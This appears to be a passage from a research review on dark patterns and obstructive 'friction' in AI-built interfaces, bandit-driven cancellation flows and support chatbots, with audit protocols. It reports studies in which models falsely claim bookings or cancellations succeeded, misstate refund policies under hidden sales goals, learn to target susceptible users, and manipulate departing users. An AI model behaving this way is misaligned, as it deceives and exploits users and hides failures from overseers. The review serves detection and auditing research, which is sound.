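The models may rarely obstruct users, but the audit was poorly suited to detecting obstruction. Each component was a single static screen without JavaScript, the code that lets a page respond to what a user does, so a model could not spread a cancellation over several screens. A better test would run a workflow audit on complete subscription services built by models.

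The pattern closest to friction was probably the one the labellers called "no way back". The earlier audit includes similar cases. Forty-one components, mostly pop-ups for memberships and newsletters, had no button to close the window. Three shopping carts gave customers no way to remove a product or return to the shop.

A model's overall share of deceptive components is a poor guide to how much friction it creates. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest share, at 46.3 per cent, but produced 14 of the 37 cases of obstruction. GPT-4.1 had a higher share, at 55.9 per cent, but produced only one case.

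### A trick or an unfinished draft?

A missing close button may be an oversight in a rough draft. In the earlier audit, the designers flagged 66 components for hiding information, and 24 of these were sign-up forms without terms of service or a privacy policy, which a developer would normally add before launch. The designers thought only 5 of the 312 components created a false belief, for example by presenting a product as discounted without giving its original price.

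The two audits counted only omissions that hurt users, so they don't show whether models' omissions favour the company overall. Researchers could test this by also counting omissions that hurt the company. If models leave out "subscribe" buttons as often as "close" buttons, the cause is probably carelessness, but if nearly all the missing elements are ones users need, the designs favour the company.

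The labels were also broad. Interface interference made up 512 of the 887 recorded uses, and it includes colour and visual prominence, which ordinary advertising also relies on. Many labels depended on the models' explanations, which customers never see, as well as on the designs. If a model explains that it chose red to create urgency, a labeller has a reason to flag a button that might otherwise have passed.

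The 55.8 per cent is not comparable with the 11 per cent of live shopping sites on which Mathur and colleagues' crawler found dark patterns, because the crawler read only text and counted whole sites instead of components. The two figures therefore don't show that AI is five times as manipulative as human designers. Chen and colleagues also compare the mix of strategies, and conclude that models use more interface interference and less social engineering than people do. That difference may partly reflect the crawler's reliance on text, where sales messages are easier to find than misleading use of colour. A fairer comparison would give human developers the same prompts, then have designers label both sets of components without knowing whether a person or a model made each one.

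### Why models do this

Models may add deceptive designs by imitation. Lin argues in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* that models learn from a web full of dark patterns and may therefore treat them as standard design. This fits the finding that more than half of the components contained a deceptive design even when the prompt mentioned no goals. In the earlier of the two component audits, the prompt also told models to make each component closely resemble one from a real shop, so imitation was part of the task. But imitation alone doesn't explain why most of the first pages in the ChatGPT study had no deceptive designs.

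The evidence for the effect of sales instructions is stronger, because Chen and colleagues varied the goals while keeping the models and components the same. Clearer photographs or a lower delivery charge can increase sales honestly, but a model that writes a single screen usually cannot provide either. It also has no customers on whom to test its ideas, but it can easily add a countdown timer. Imitation and instructions probably work together, since a request for more sales may lead the model to copy the parts of the web that sell most aggressively.

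Missing context is a third possible cause. A model that writes a membership form may not have information about the price, the renewal terms or whether a discount is real. The earlier component audit made this problem worse by telling models not to use general placeholder text, so they had to invent these details or omit them. Neither component audit varied how much information the models had about the shop. Researchers could measure the effect by including the shop's actual prices, terms and cancellation rules in half of the prompts. If invented offers and missing terms largely disappeared, the remedy would be to give models better information rather than ethical instructions.

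### Newer models and design tools

Newer models have replaced all those in these studies, so the percentages describe past systems. The share of components with a deceptive design rose from 37 per cent in the first audit to 55.8 per cent in the second, but this doesn't show a trend because the second audit used different components and a different labelling scheme. In the second audit, the two models designed for step-by-step reasoning, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest shares, at 60.4 and 60.7 per cent. That audit covered only four models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

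Many people now build websites with specialised tools instead of pasting code from a chatbot. *When Designers Meet GenAI*, by Ye, Hu and colleagues, tested three tools that turn a written description into a working interface. The tasks included deleting an account and unsubscribing from a newsletter, which are more relevant to friction than most shop components. All three tools produced dark patterns, and none had a built-in safeguard against them. They produced fewer, but still some, when designers' prompts included ethical or privacy requirements. The researchers chose tasks in which at least five earlier papers had reported dark patterns, so the results don't show how common the problem is in everyday design work.

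Lin has proposed a test of coding agents and website builders, which can produce whole processes as well as single screens. It would collect 600 designs from Cursor, v0 and Framer AI, using prompts that range from neutral to business-focused to openly manipulative, such as a request for a cancellation process that is as difficult as possible to leave. Comparing designs from the neutral and business prompts would show whether sales goals lengthen the process, and the manipulative prompts would show whether the tools refuse such requests. The proposal was published in June 2026 and has no results yet.

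A website could also have a model write each page as a visitor arrives. No developer would see the page before the visitor did, so an error that would be harmless in a draft would affect the visitor immediately.

### Asking for better designs

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tried three new instructions with the models that had produced the fewest and the most deceptive components. Each model wrote six types of component six times with each instruction. The researchers compared the results with the matching components from the first experiment:

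| Added instruction | DeepSeek-V3 (of 36) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 36) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 22 | 54.2% |
| User-centred goals | 22 | 19 | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 18 | 17 | 48.6% |
| Six rules that define deceptive design | 17 | 16 | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values | 17 | 11 | 38.9% |

The human-values rules worked best. They told the model, among other things, to protect users' economic interests, ensure informed consent and help users feel calm and in control. With these rules, the share of deceptive components was 15.3 percentage points lower than with no added instruction, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 31 points to a rise of about 1).

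All of the improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved while DeepSeek's stayed the same, so developers can't assume an instruction that works with one model will work with another. Chen and colleagues think the values helped because the model could turn them into specific choices, such as a "View Details" button in place of "Buy Now". The user-centred goals may have failed because they left more room for interpretation. For example, some sales banners used bright colours to achieve "high visibility".

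The experiment provides little evidence about friction because the six components did not include cancellation. The labellers found no obstruction in the components made without an added instruction, and two cases in those made with the human-values rules. Chen and colleagues also did not combine these rules with business goals, which would be a useful next test because a real shop usually wants sales even if it also wants to treat customers fairly.

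### Finding and repairing the designs

Many developers would miss the problems even if they reviewed the generated page before publishing it. Ye and colleagues studied 17 professional designers, fewer than a quarter of whom had heard of dark patterns. Even after the researchers explained the idea, most of the designers failed to spot such patterns in the interfaces they had just generated. Many thought the designs were good for both users and the business, and said they would use them in their own work.

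The participants in the ChatGPT study were also mostly unconcerned. When the researchers asked directly about the morality of the finished pages, only 4 of the 20 objected to the invented reviews or the pressure on customers, though 17 said that whoever wrote the prompts should be responsible for the consequences. The participants might have taken more care with a real shop.

*UX experts vs. AI* (Nwokeji, Nkwo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and models detect dark patterns. People judged 200 interface images that GPT-4.1 had generated, in matched pairs with and without dark patterns, while models judged 200 screenshots of interfaces made by people. Because the two groups judged different images, a gap between their scores could come from the images rather than the judges. Dark patterns that researchers generate for a test may also be easier to spot than the unrequested ones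 a developer would need to catch in review.

Models can also try to remove dark patterns. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, gave GPT-4o the code of 22 manipulative pages and four fair ones, all made by the researchers. They used either the single instruction "Make that less manipulative" or a longer version with 12 extra rules. They then fed each new version back to the model for further changes, and repeated the whole process five times. The results were best after three rounds:

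| Result for the manipulative pages | Short instruction | With 12 extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| Page broken or seriously wrong | 16% | 3% |

With the short instruction, GPT-4o sometimes removed buttons that customers needed, and once it changed a product's size from XXL to XL. The extra rules prevented many of these errors, but the researchers wrote them after seeing its errors on the same 26 pages, so the success rate on unfamiliar pages would probably be lower.

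Schäfer and colleagues left out obstruction because changing a page in the customer's browser often can't remove it. If a company accepts cancellations only by telephone, for example, new code on the customer's computer won't create an online option. GPT-4o falsely stated on some of the pages that customers could cancel a subscription at any time. On a real site, that could lead someone to join a service that is hard to leave. A developer with control of the whole site could have a model shorten the cancellation process, but would then need to test it from start to finish.

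## What changes when software adjusts friction for each user?

Unlike a language model that writes a page once, a system on a live website can learn which version makes customers stay, because it records what each customer does and can change what the next one sees. If it also uses information about each customer, it may obstruct only the people most likely to give up, which is much harder for an auditor to detect.

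### How a bandit algorithm picks a cancellation flow

After an ordinary A/B test, someone decides which variant to keep. A bandit algorithm makes that decision continuously, sending more users to whichever variant has scored best so far. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because the problem resembles that of a gambler who has to divide coins between trying several machines and playing the one that has paid out most.

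Take an invented streaming service that costs $15 a month. Of the members who start its short cancellation flow, 92 per cent finish, against 78 per cent in a longer flow. The company sets the algorithm to increase next month's revenue from members who try to cancel. A simple version works like this:

1. Each of the first 200 members who try to cancel gets one of the two flows at random.
2. The algorithm records $15 for every member who pays for another month and nothing for the others.
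3. It averages these amounts for each flow.
4. Nine times out of ten, it gives the next member the flow with the higher average. The tenth time it chooses at random, in case the early results were misleading.
5. It updates the averages and goes back to step 4.

In the short flow, 8 in 100 members stay, which is worth $1.20 per attempt. In the long flow, 22 in 100 stay, which is worth $3.30. The long flow earns $2.10 more per attempt in the first month. After about 100 attempts at each flow, the long one has a more than 99 per cent chance of being ahead, and about 95 per cent of members then get the long flow.

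The company supplied only two flows and a revenue target, and nobody asked for obstruction. An ordinary A/B test can have a similar result, as when a smaller "Sponsored" label increases clicks on an advertisement because fewer people realise it is one. But someone who reviews an A/B test can ask why a version won, whereas a bandit algorithm can adopt the winner before anyone looks.

How good the long flow looks also depends on the one-month target. Members who gave up may keep paying for several months, which would make the long flow look even better over a longer period, but some may resent the company and never return. In the newspaper experiment, automatic renewal produced more subscribers for several months but fewer after about a year, so a system that counted only the early months would have chosen it.

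### Putting a price on lost time

The company can change the algorithm's choice by subtracting costs from the revenue. Suppose one member in 20 complains about the long flow, and each complaint costs $20 to handle. That is $1.00 per attempt. Suppose also that the long flow takes six extra minutes, which the company values at 25 cents a minute:

| Per cancellation attempt | Short flow | Long flow |
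|---|---|---|
| Revenue next month | $1.20 | $3.30 |
| Extra complaints | $0 | −$1.00 |
| Members' extra time | $0 | −$1.50 |
| Score | $1.20 | $0.80 |

The short flow now scores 40 cents higher. Counting complaints alone would not have changed the result, because the long flow would still have scored $2.30. The company has its own reason to count complaints, since it pays for them, but it is members who lose the time. Someone has to decide to count that time and set a price for it. At any price below about $11 an hour, the algorithm would go back to the long flow.

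Chatbot developers make similar trade-offs when they decide how much weight to give each goal in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Meta's chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety. They varied only the weight on the predicted likelihood that a user would give a reply a heart emoji. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7 per cent over a weight of zero, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28 per cent.

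The version with the highest weight also started ending conversations unnecessarily, because users often give a heart to a friendly closing message. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. This probably irritated people more than it trapped them, but a chatbot that ended a refund conversation too early would be obstructing the customer.

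One remedy is to score several behaviours separately. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system that predicts a set of user behaviours instead of a single positive reaction, so that developers can notice an exploit and give the behaviour behind it a negative score. A subscription service could give abandoned cancellations a negative score, but only if it were willing to lose the revenue they bring in.

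### Why personalisation weakens the remedy

A contextual bandit also uses information about the user, such as the device, the time of day or how often she has left a task unfinished. It estimates which variant scores best for people like her. Suppose the streaming service's 78 per cent completion rate for the long flow is an average of two very different groups:

| Group | Share of members | Finish short flow | Finish long flow | Revenue gain from long flow | Gain after $2.50 in costs |
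|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 80% | 92% | 90% | $0.30 | −$2.20 |
| Easily worn out | 20% | 92% | 30% | $9.30 | +$6.80 |
| Everyone | 100% | 92% | 78% | $2.10 | −$0.40 |

When everyone gets the same flow, the costs for complaints and time are enough to make the algorithm choose the short one. With personalisation, the same costs protect only the persistent members. The other fifth get the long flow, because each of them brings in far more than the costs. To do this, the algorithm needs only some information that correlates with giving up, not a label such as "easily worn out".

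An average cost per attempt is therefore a weak safeguard. The company could instead refund the next payment of anyone who started to cancel and then didn't use the service. If nine in ten of the extra payments came from such people, refunds would reduce the $9.30 gain to 93 cents, less than the cost of the complaints. The algorithm would then not be rewarded for choosing the long flow for either group.

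### Building a flow one page at a time

A bandit chooses between variants that someone has already made. Reinforcement learning can choose a whole sequence of actions, such as which page a member gets next. After each action the system receives a reward, which may be zero, and estimates:

value of an action = immediate reward + expected value of what follows

Suppose the system can add a survey, a discount offer or a request to log in again. The survey brings in no money itself. But if members who have just filled it in are more likely to give up at the login page, the survey leads to revenue later and its estimated value rises. The system could learn to combine the survey with the login request, even though each page might look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that page.

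A language model's action is usually the reply itself, so the model has no fixed list of options. Developers score the replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model can learn tactics its developers never wrote down, including tactics that work on only a few people.

### Models that learned whom to target

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this could happen. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. The researchers then repeatedly trained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

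In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users who were tempted by things like drugs or violence. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the text didn't describe these users as gullible.

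Standard safety tests did not detect the change. The model trained with users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible scored about the same as the original on tests of toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Averages can also hide targeted friction. If the streaming service gave its long flow to 2 per cent of members, all of whom were easily worn out, the overall completion rate would fall only from 92 to about 91 per cent.

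Another experiment is closer to friction. Simulated users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error. Because users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the obvious lies, but the model began to talk users out of booking in ways that could pass for advice, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. All the simulated users rated replies in the same way, so the model was not targeting particular users.

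No real people took part in either experiment, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested the idea again with 11 models in three settings. Selective exploitation appeared again, but it depended on the model and the situation. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting, but exploited these users more when acting as general chatbots that gave advice or discussed politics.

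The difference seems to come partly from how the model could recognise susceptible users. In the therapy setting, the instructions described them openly, and larger models tended to be more careful. In the other settings, the model had to infer susceptibility from the way people wrote, such as whether they seemed to want approval. Larger models were better at this and used what they inferred. A company's service chatbot would probably also have to rely on indirect signs, so choosing a larger model might not make it safer.

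Safety training helped in the therapy setting. Two much larger models without it exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. The training method probably mattered too. Williams and colleagues selected the most extreme of 160 conversations in each round, so a rare harmful reply could strongly influence the model. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which makes it harder for a model to learn something it almost never writes.

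The follow-up doesn't retest the 2 per cent result, because half of its simulated users were susceptible. Its largest model had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it provides little evidence about the much larger models that companies can now use. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers checked did not predict which models would become exploitative, so a company would have to test its model after training, in the setting where customers will use it.

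### Targeting on instruction

A company can also target individual users without training the model further. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to promote a particular option. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

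To find out whether models were targeting vulnerable customers or simply selling harder to everyone, the researchers used pairs of messages that differed by one sentence. One customer said that money was extremely tight, and the other said that money was not an issue. The researchers measured how often the model used that sentence to push the option, with and without the sales goal:

targeting = increase for the vulnerable customer − increase for the matched customer

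Across nine models with publicly available weights, the sales goal increased this kind of pressure by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for the customers they were matched with (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 12.4). For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these vulnerabilities. But GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the sales goal, pushing the option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, so a capable model does not inevitably target vulnerable customers.

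### What test accounts can find

Auditors can use the same matched design on a website by creating pairs of test accounts that differ in one respect. How many accounts they need depends on how the company assigns its variants. If a variant reaches a random share p of users, the chance that n independent accounts all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor with 50 accounts has a 36 per cent chance of missing a variant that reaches 2 per cent of users. The auditor needs 149 accounts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At $15 each, those subscriptions would cost $2,235 for the first month at one company.

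One sighting may not be enough, since the company could call it a technical fault. The auditor needs more than 450 accounts for a 95 per cent chance of at least five sightings. More accounts are also needed if the auditor uses software that misses some cases. If the software detects three in four of the long flows it checks, the auditor needs 199 accounts instead of 149 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one detection.

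These figures assume that each account gets its variant independently. If the company assigns variants by payment card or device, 149 accounts that share one card may all get the same flow. A bandit also changes each flow's share of users over time. A flow that reaches half of users in March may reach 5 per cent in April, so spreading the visits over several weeks is better than making them all on one day.

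The bandit's occasional random choices can help the auditor, though. In the streaming example, about one member in 20 still gets the short flow after the bandit has started to favor the long one. A recording of the short flow would prove that the company has a working alternative with less friction.

An audit that uses only new accounts can miss personalised friction, however many accounts it tests, because new accounts lack the history that triggers the long flow. If 149 new accounts all get the short flow, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 2 per cent of new accounts get the long one, but has learned nothing about older accounts.

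An auditor can keep test accounts for years or give them a realistic history, but has to guess which part of the history matters. Age and income may be the wrong things to imitate. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's susceptibility to manipulative chatbot messages varied with wording and context, and suggests that it is not necessarily a fixed trait. A system might therefore adjust friction to a user's situation, such as trying to cancel late at night after a failed payment. Testing several such situations with matched accounts takes less work than inventing hundreds of complete customers.

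### Donated data and complaints

Real users have the histories that test accounts lack. In data donation, volunteers give researchers records of what a service showed them, for example through a browser extension that saves each page of a cancellation flow. Researchers can then compare the flows shown to long-standing and new customers.

Recordings from volunteers can miss a variant of the cancellation process because few volunteers will be cancelling at any given time. Suppose 2,000 subscribers to one service take part and 3 per cent of them try to cancel in a month, which gives 60 recordings. If the service shows a variant to 2 per cent of members at random, there is a 30 per cent chance that none of the recordings contains it. Researchers could ask volunteers to start cancelling and stop before the last step, but that might change how the system treats them later.

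People who install a research extension may be more confident with technology than average, and so less likely to get a flow meant for people who give up easily. The extension's recordings can contain names, payment details and private messages, which researchers would need to remove before sharing the recordings. Even if older customers get longer flows, the reason may be something other than age that they have in common, such as an old payment plan.

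Complaints come from people who experienced the friction. If 100,000 members try to cancel, 2 per cent get the long cancellation flow and one in 20 of those complains, the company receives 100 complaints about a variant that a test with 50 accounts could easily miss. But many people complain only to the company or not at all, and complaints don't show how many others got the same flow.

| Evidence | Can it reach people with unusual histories? | Can it show how common a variant is? | Can it show why someone got it? |
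|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Only if the auditor can recreate the history | Yes, among similar accounts | Yes, with matched pairs |
| Donated data | Yes, if those people volunteer | Roughly | Seldom |
| Complaints | Yes, if they notice and complain | No | Seldom |

The three methods work best in sequence. Complaints may suggest that long-standing customers have more trouble cancelling, and donated recordings can show whether their cancellation process is longer. The auditor can then build matched accounts to test the most likely reason for the difference. This may still fail if the company uses hundreds of facts about each customer, and the auditor would then need the company's own records.

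### Do companies personalise friction now?

There is very little public evidence that companies adjust friction for each user. No regulator or researcher appears to have documented a company making cancellation or refunds harder for people whom software had identified as likely to give up. Amazon considered a longer process for some customers in 2021, but the public record doesn't show that it built one. Dark patterns tailored to individual users had long been predicted but were still rare in 2020, probably because companies had easier ways to increase revenue.

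Regulators are concerned about personalisation more generally. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) reports that a 2024 review found the EU's main consumer laws were becoming less effective against personalisation, dark patterns and addictive design. However, personalisation includes ordinary practices such as recommendations and targeted offers, so this doesn't show that companies are personalising obstruction.

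There is better evidence that companies train chatbots on what real users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of its social chatbots to increase engagement. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by as much as 19.4 per cent on a measure of how much active users engaged. Neither this paper nor Meta's experiment with heart emojis reports friction aimed at susceptible users.

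One version that Meta trained this way received very high scores from the model that rated replies during training, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent when real people used it. Nie and colleagues concluded that predictions of reactions such as a thumbs-up were too easy to exploit to serve as a direct training reward, and used them only to help select training examples. Meta noticed the failure because it hurt a measure the company cared about. Friction that increases retention would produce no such warning, because it would improve the company's figures.

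The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that personalised friction is rare. Test accounts would usually miss it, and most people who encountered it could not know that other customers had an easier route. It is technically easy to build, since a contextual bandit needs only a few variants and some customer data. Many companies may still avoid it because of the legal risk, or because a single long flow for everyone already makes enough money.

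## How can friction be detected in a conversation with a chatbot?

An auditor can detect friction in a conversation by making a clear request, such as to cancel a subscription, and recording what the chatbot does until the request succeeds or the conversation reaches a set limit. The auditor repeats this many times and compares the results with those from a plain form for the same task. The auditor looks for conversations in which the chatbot delays, changes the subject or applies pressure after a user has asked to cancel, leave, get a refund or reach a person.

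Friction in a conversation with a chatbot lies in the sequence of messages, since each reply may be reasonable by itself. A good support agent might ask why a customer is leaving or suggest a help page, but it is friction when the chatbot asks a third question after the customer has repeated her request twice. Counting clicks doesn't detect this, because the customer may click only "send". Results also vary between runs, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The same request may succeed after two messages in one run and fail after ten in the next.

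### When users say goodbye

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's next reply. They did this 200 times on each app and judged the replies by hand.

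Together, five of the apps responded manipulatively in 37.4 per cent of 1,000 cases, with rates from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it claimed to need the user, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, or acted out holding the user back. The sixth, the wellness app Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so companion chatbots can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

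On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the rates partly depend on which characters came up. They also recorded only one reply to each farewell, so the results don't show how many times a user would have to say goodbye. Users often leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, only 12 to 23 per cent contained a farewell, although the share was higher in long conversations.

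To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each participant received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 |
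| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

The hint produced nearly 16 times as many messages as the plain goodbye. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained part of the effect of all the manipulative replies, but enjoyment explained none of either effect. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. A company that measured only engagement would have counted these attempts to leave as a success.

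The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less determined to leave than real users. The friction added at most about 80 seconds on average, and participants could click an "End Conversation" button at any time. A customer who needs a chatbot to process her refund can't simply close the window.

In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so auditors can detect its effect with a short test. In another, different participants read an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The reply that acted out restraint raised the average rating from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale, but the hint left it almost unchanged, at 43, so the most effective tactic may produce few complaints.

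### What benchmarks and catalogues cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that researchers can give to many models. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts to elicit six behaviours:

- Brand bias: favouring the developer's own products.
- User retention: fostering a sense of friendship with the user.
- Sycophancy: reinforcing the user's beliefs dishonestly.
- Anthropomorphism: presenting the chatbot as a person.
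- Harmful generation: producing dangerous or misleading content.
- Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it.

DarkBench gave every prompt once to each of 14 models, and three of the same models judged whether each reply contained the manipulative behaviour the prompt was testing for. On average, 48 per cent of replies did, ranging from 13 per cent for sycophancy to 79 per cent for sneaking. The rate for user retention was 77 per cent, but this category has little to do with stopping people from leaving. In its prompts, users ask for friendship or emotional support, and a warm reply can count against the model. DarkBench also only tests single replies, so it can't detect friction that builds up over a conversation.

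The 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun on current models. Newer benchmarks test longer conversations. *CogManip* (2026), for example, scores 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies in 13,000 dialogues with a simulated user.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, published a broader catalogue, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, in May 2026. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) reviewed earlier lists of dark patterns, selected 37 that could apply to chatbots, and grouped them into five areas: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, prolonging use, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money.

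Several of the 37 patterns involve friction, such as making an account difficult to delete or playing on a user's emotions when she tries to leave. One example is a ChatGPT pop-up that suggested taking a break but made "Keep chatting" the prominent button. However, many of the patterns are possibilities the researchers inferred from other technologies. They had not observed any chatbot demanding payment to preserve a user's memories, for example, and had no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments. The catalogue helps an auditor decide what to look for but doesn't show how common each pattern is.

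The catalogue also overstates one result from the companion apps. It reports that 21 per cent of replies implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot, but that is the share of manipulative replies only. The share of all replies from the five apps was about 8 per cent.

### What users notice

Users do not reliably detect manipulation in conversation. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people a manipulative reply and a neutral one in each of eleven scenarios. Participants readily noticed blatant cues, such as a chatbot posing as an authority or intruding on their privacy, but often took politeness, flattery and long-winded answers for ordinary help. Some recognised a manipulative reply and preferred it anyway because it was comforting or convenient. Real users would probably notice less, since they don't see a neutral reply for comparison.

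*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 people in live conversations about planning a trip and preparing for a work presentation. The chatbot followed a script that included manipulative replies, and 80 per cent of participants flagged none of them. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of steered recommendations people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent, but didn't make people significantly more likely to flag manipulation. An auditor should therefore measure what users do as well as ask what they noticed.

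Neither study involved blocked requests, which are easier to notice in one respect, because someone who has asked for a refund three times knows she hasn't received it. But she may not know whether the chatbot could have given it to her.

### Support bots that deny what customers are owed

The FTC alleged a shortage of staff at Shein, but a shortage doesn't show what a support bot does when a customer asks for a person. Researchers seem to have studied refunds and cancellations more closely than requests to reach a person.

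*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test of 18 models as customer-service agents. The 112 cases cover eight areas, including retail refunds, airline refunds and subscription cancellation. In 64 cases the customer is entitled to what she asks for, and in the other 48 a refusal is correct. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers score the model for deception only if it answers correctly, so a later denial is unlikely to be due to ignorance.

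The model then receives a private goal that favours the company, with no instruction to lie. Some models rarely made false claims in this setting, while others made them in several areas. Telling models directly to deny the entitlement made most of them considerably more deceptive. In five of the eight areas, the most common tactic was to misstate the company's policy. A misstated policy is an effective obstacle because the customer has to find and read the real one to dispute it.

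The test used simulated customers and business goals written by the researchers. The results show that some models will obstruct a customer under commercial pressure, but not how often companies apply it.

### A test protocol

An auditor can test a company's chatbot as follows:

1. Choose a request that the company's written terms clearly allow, and set up test accounts with the same plan and history.
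2. Prepare a scripted user, who sends fixed messages in a fixed order, and a simulated user, a language model that pursues the same goal but can answer unexpected questions.
3. State the request clearly at the start, and repeat it whenever the chatbot neither acts on it nor asks for something it needs.
4. Stop after a fixed number of messages, such as twelve, and count the run as unfinished.
5. Check the account to see whether the request went through.
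6. Repeat the test on different days, and complete the same task through a plain form.

The scripted user makes runs easier to compare, but its replies may not fit the chatbot's questions. The simulated user answers those questions better but adds its own variation between runs.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Completion rate | Runs in which the account shows that the request succeeded ÷ all runs |
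| Turns to completion | Messages the customer sends before the request succeeds |
| Deflections | Replies after a clear request that neither advance it nor ask for something it requires |
| False statements | Claims that the company's terms or the account records contradict |
| Excess turns | Turns to completion − turns the plain version needs |

The account check matters because a conversation can end with a false report of success. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which AI agents tried to cancel users' subscriptions through obstructive processes. In 184 of the 440 attempts that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. One very small model produced more than half of these false reports, but an auditor who trusts a simulated customer's report could also wrongly conclude that a cancellation succeeded.

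Repeated runs are necessary because the results vary by chance. If 30 of 50 runs succeed, the completion rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 46 to 74. With 120 successes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to about 53 to 67.

As with failed searches on a website, leaving unfinished runs out of the average would make the chatbot look better than it is. A fairer summary is the share of all runs that succeed within three, six and twelve turns.

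The plain version should include only what the task requires. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a retailer's refund agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility before it moves any money. The customer normally has to help only with the first two. If a chatbot asks her to explain the refund policy or describe her feelings about the product, those turns are excess.

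An auditor needs to judge the purpose of a chatbot's deflections as well as count them. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports 2,550 conversations in which simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots. The user refused again only if the chatbot kept recommending outside help, so the researchers could count how many refusals it took before the chatbot stopped. An auditor would need a similar count for a support bot. But the persistence in this study is meant to protect the user, whereas a support bot that keeps asking a customer to reconsider mainly protects the company's revenue. The study also found large changes between older and newer versions of OpenAI's models, so an auditor should repeat a test when the company changes its model.

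### How realistic are simulated customers?

Simulated customers tend to make a chatbot look easier to deal with than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models that played the customer in 165 airline and retail service tasks. The models were more cooperative than people, gave more of the necessary information at once, and were less likely to object when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

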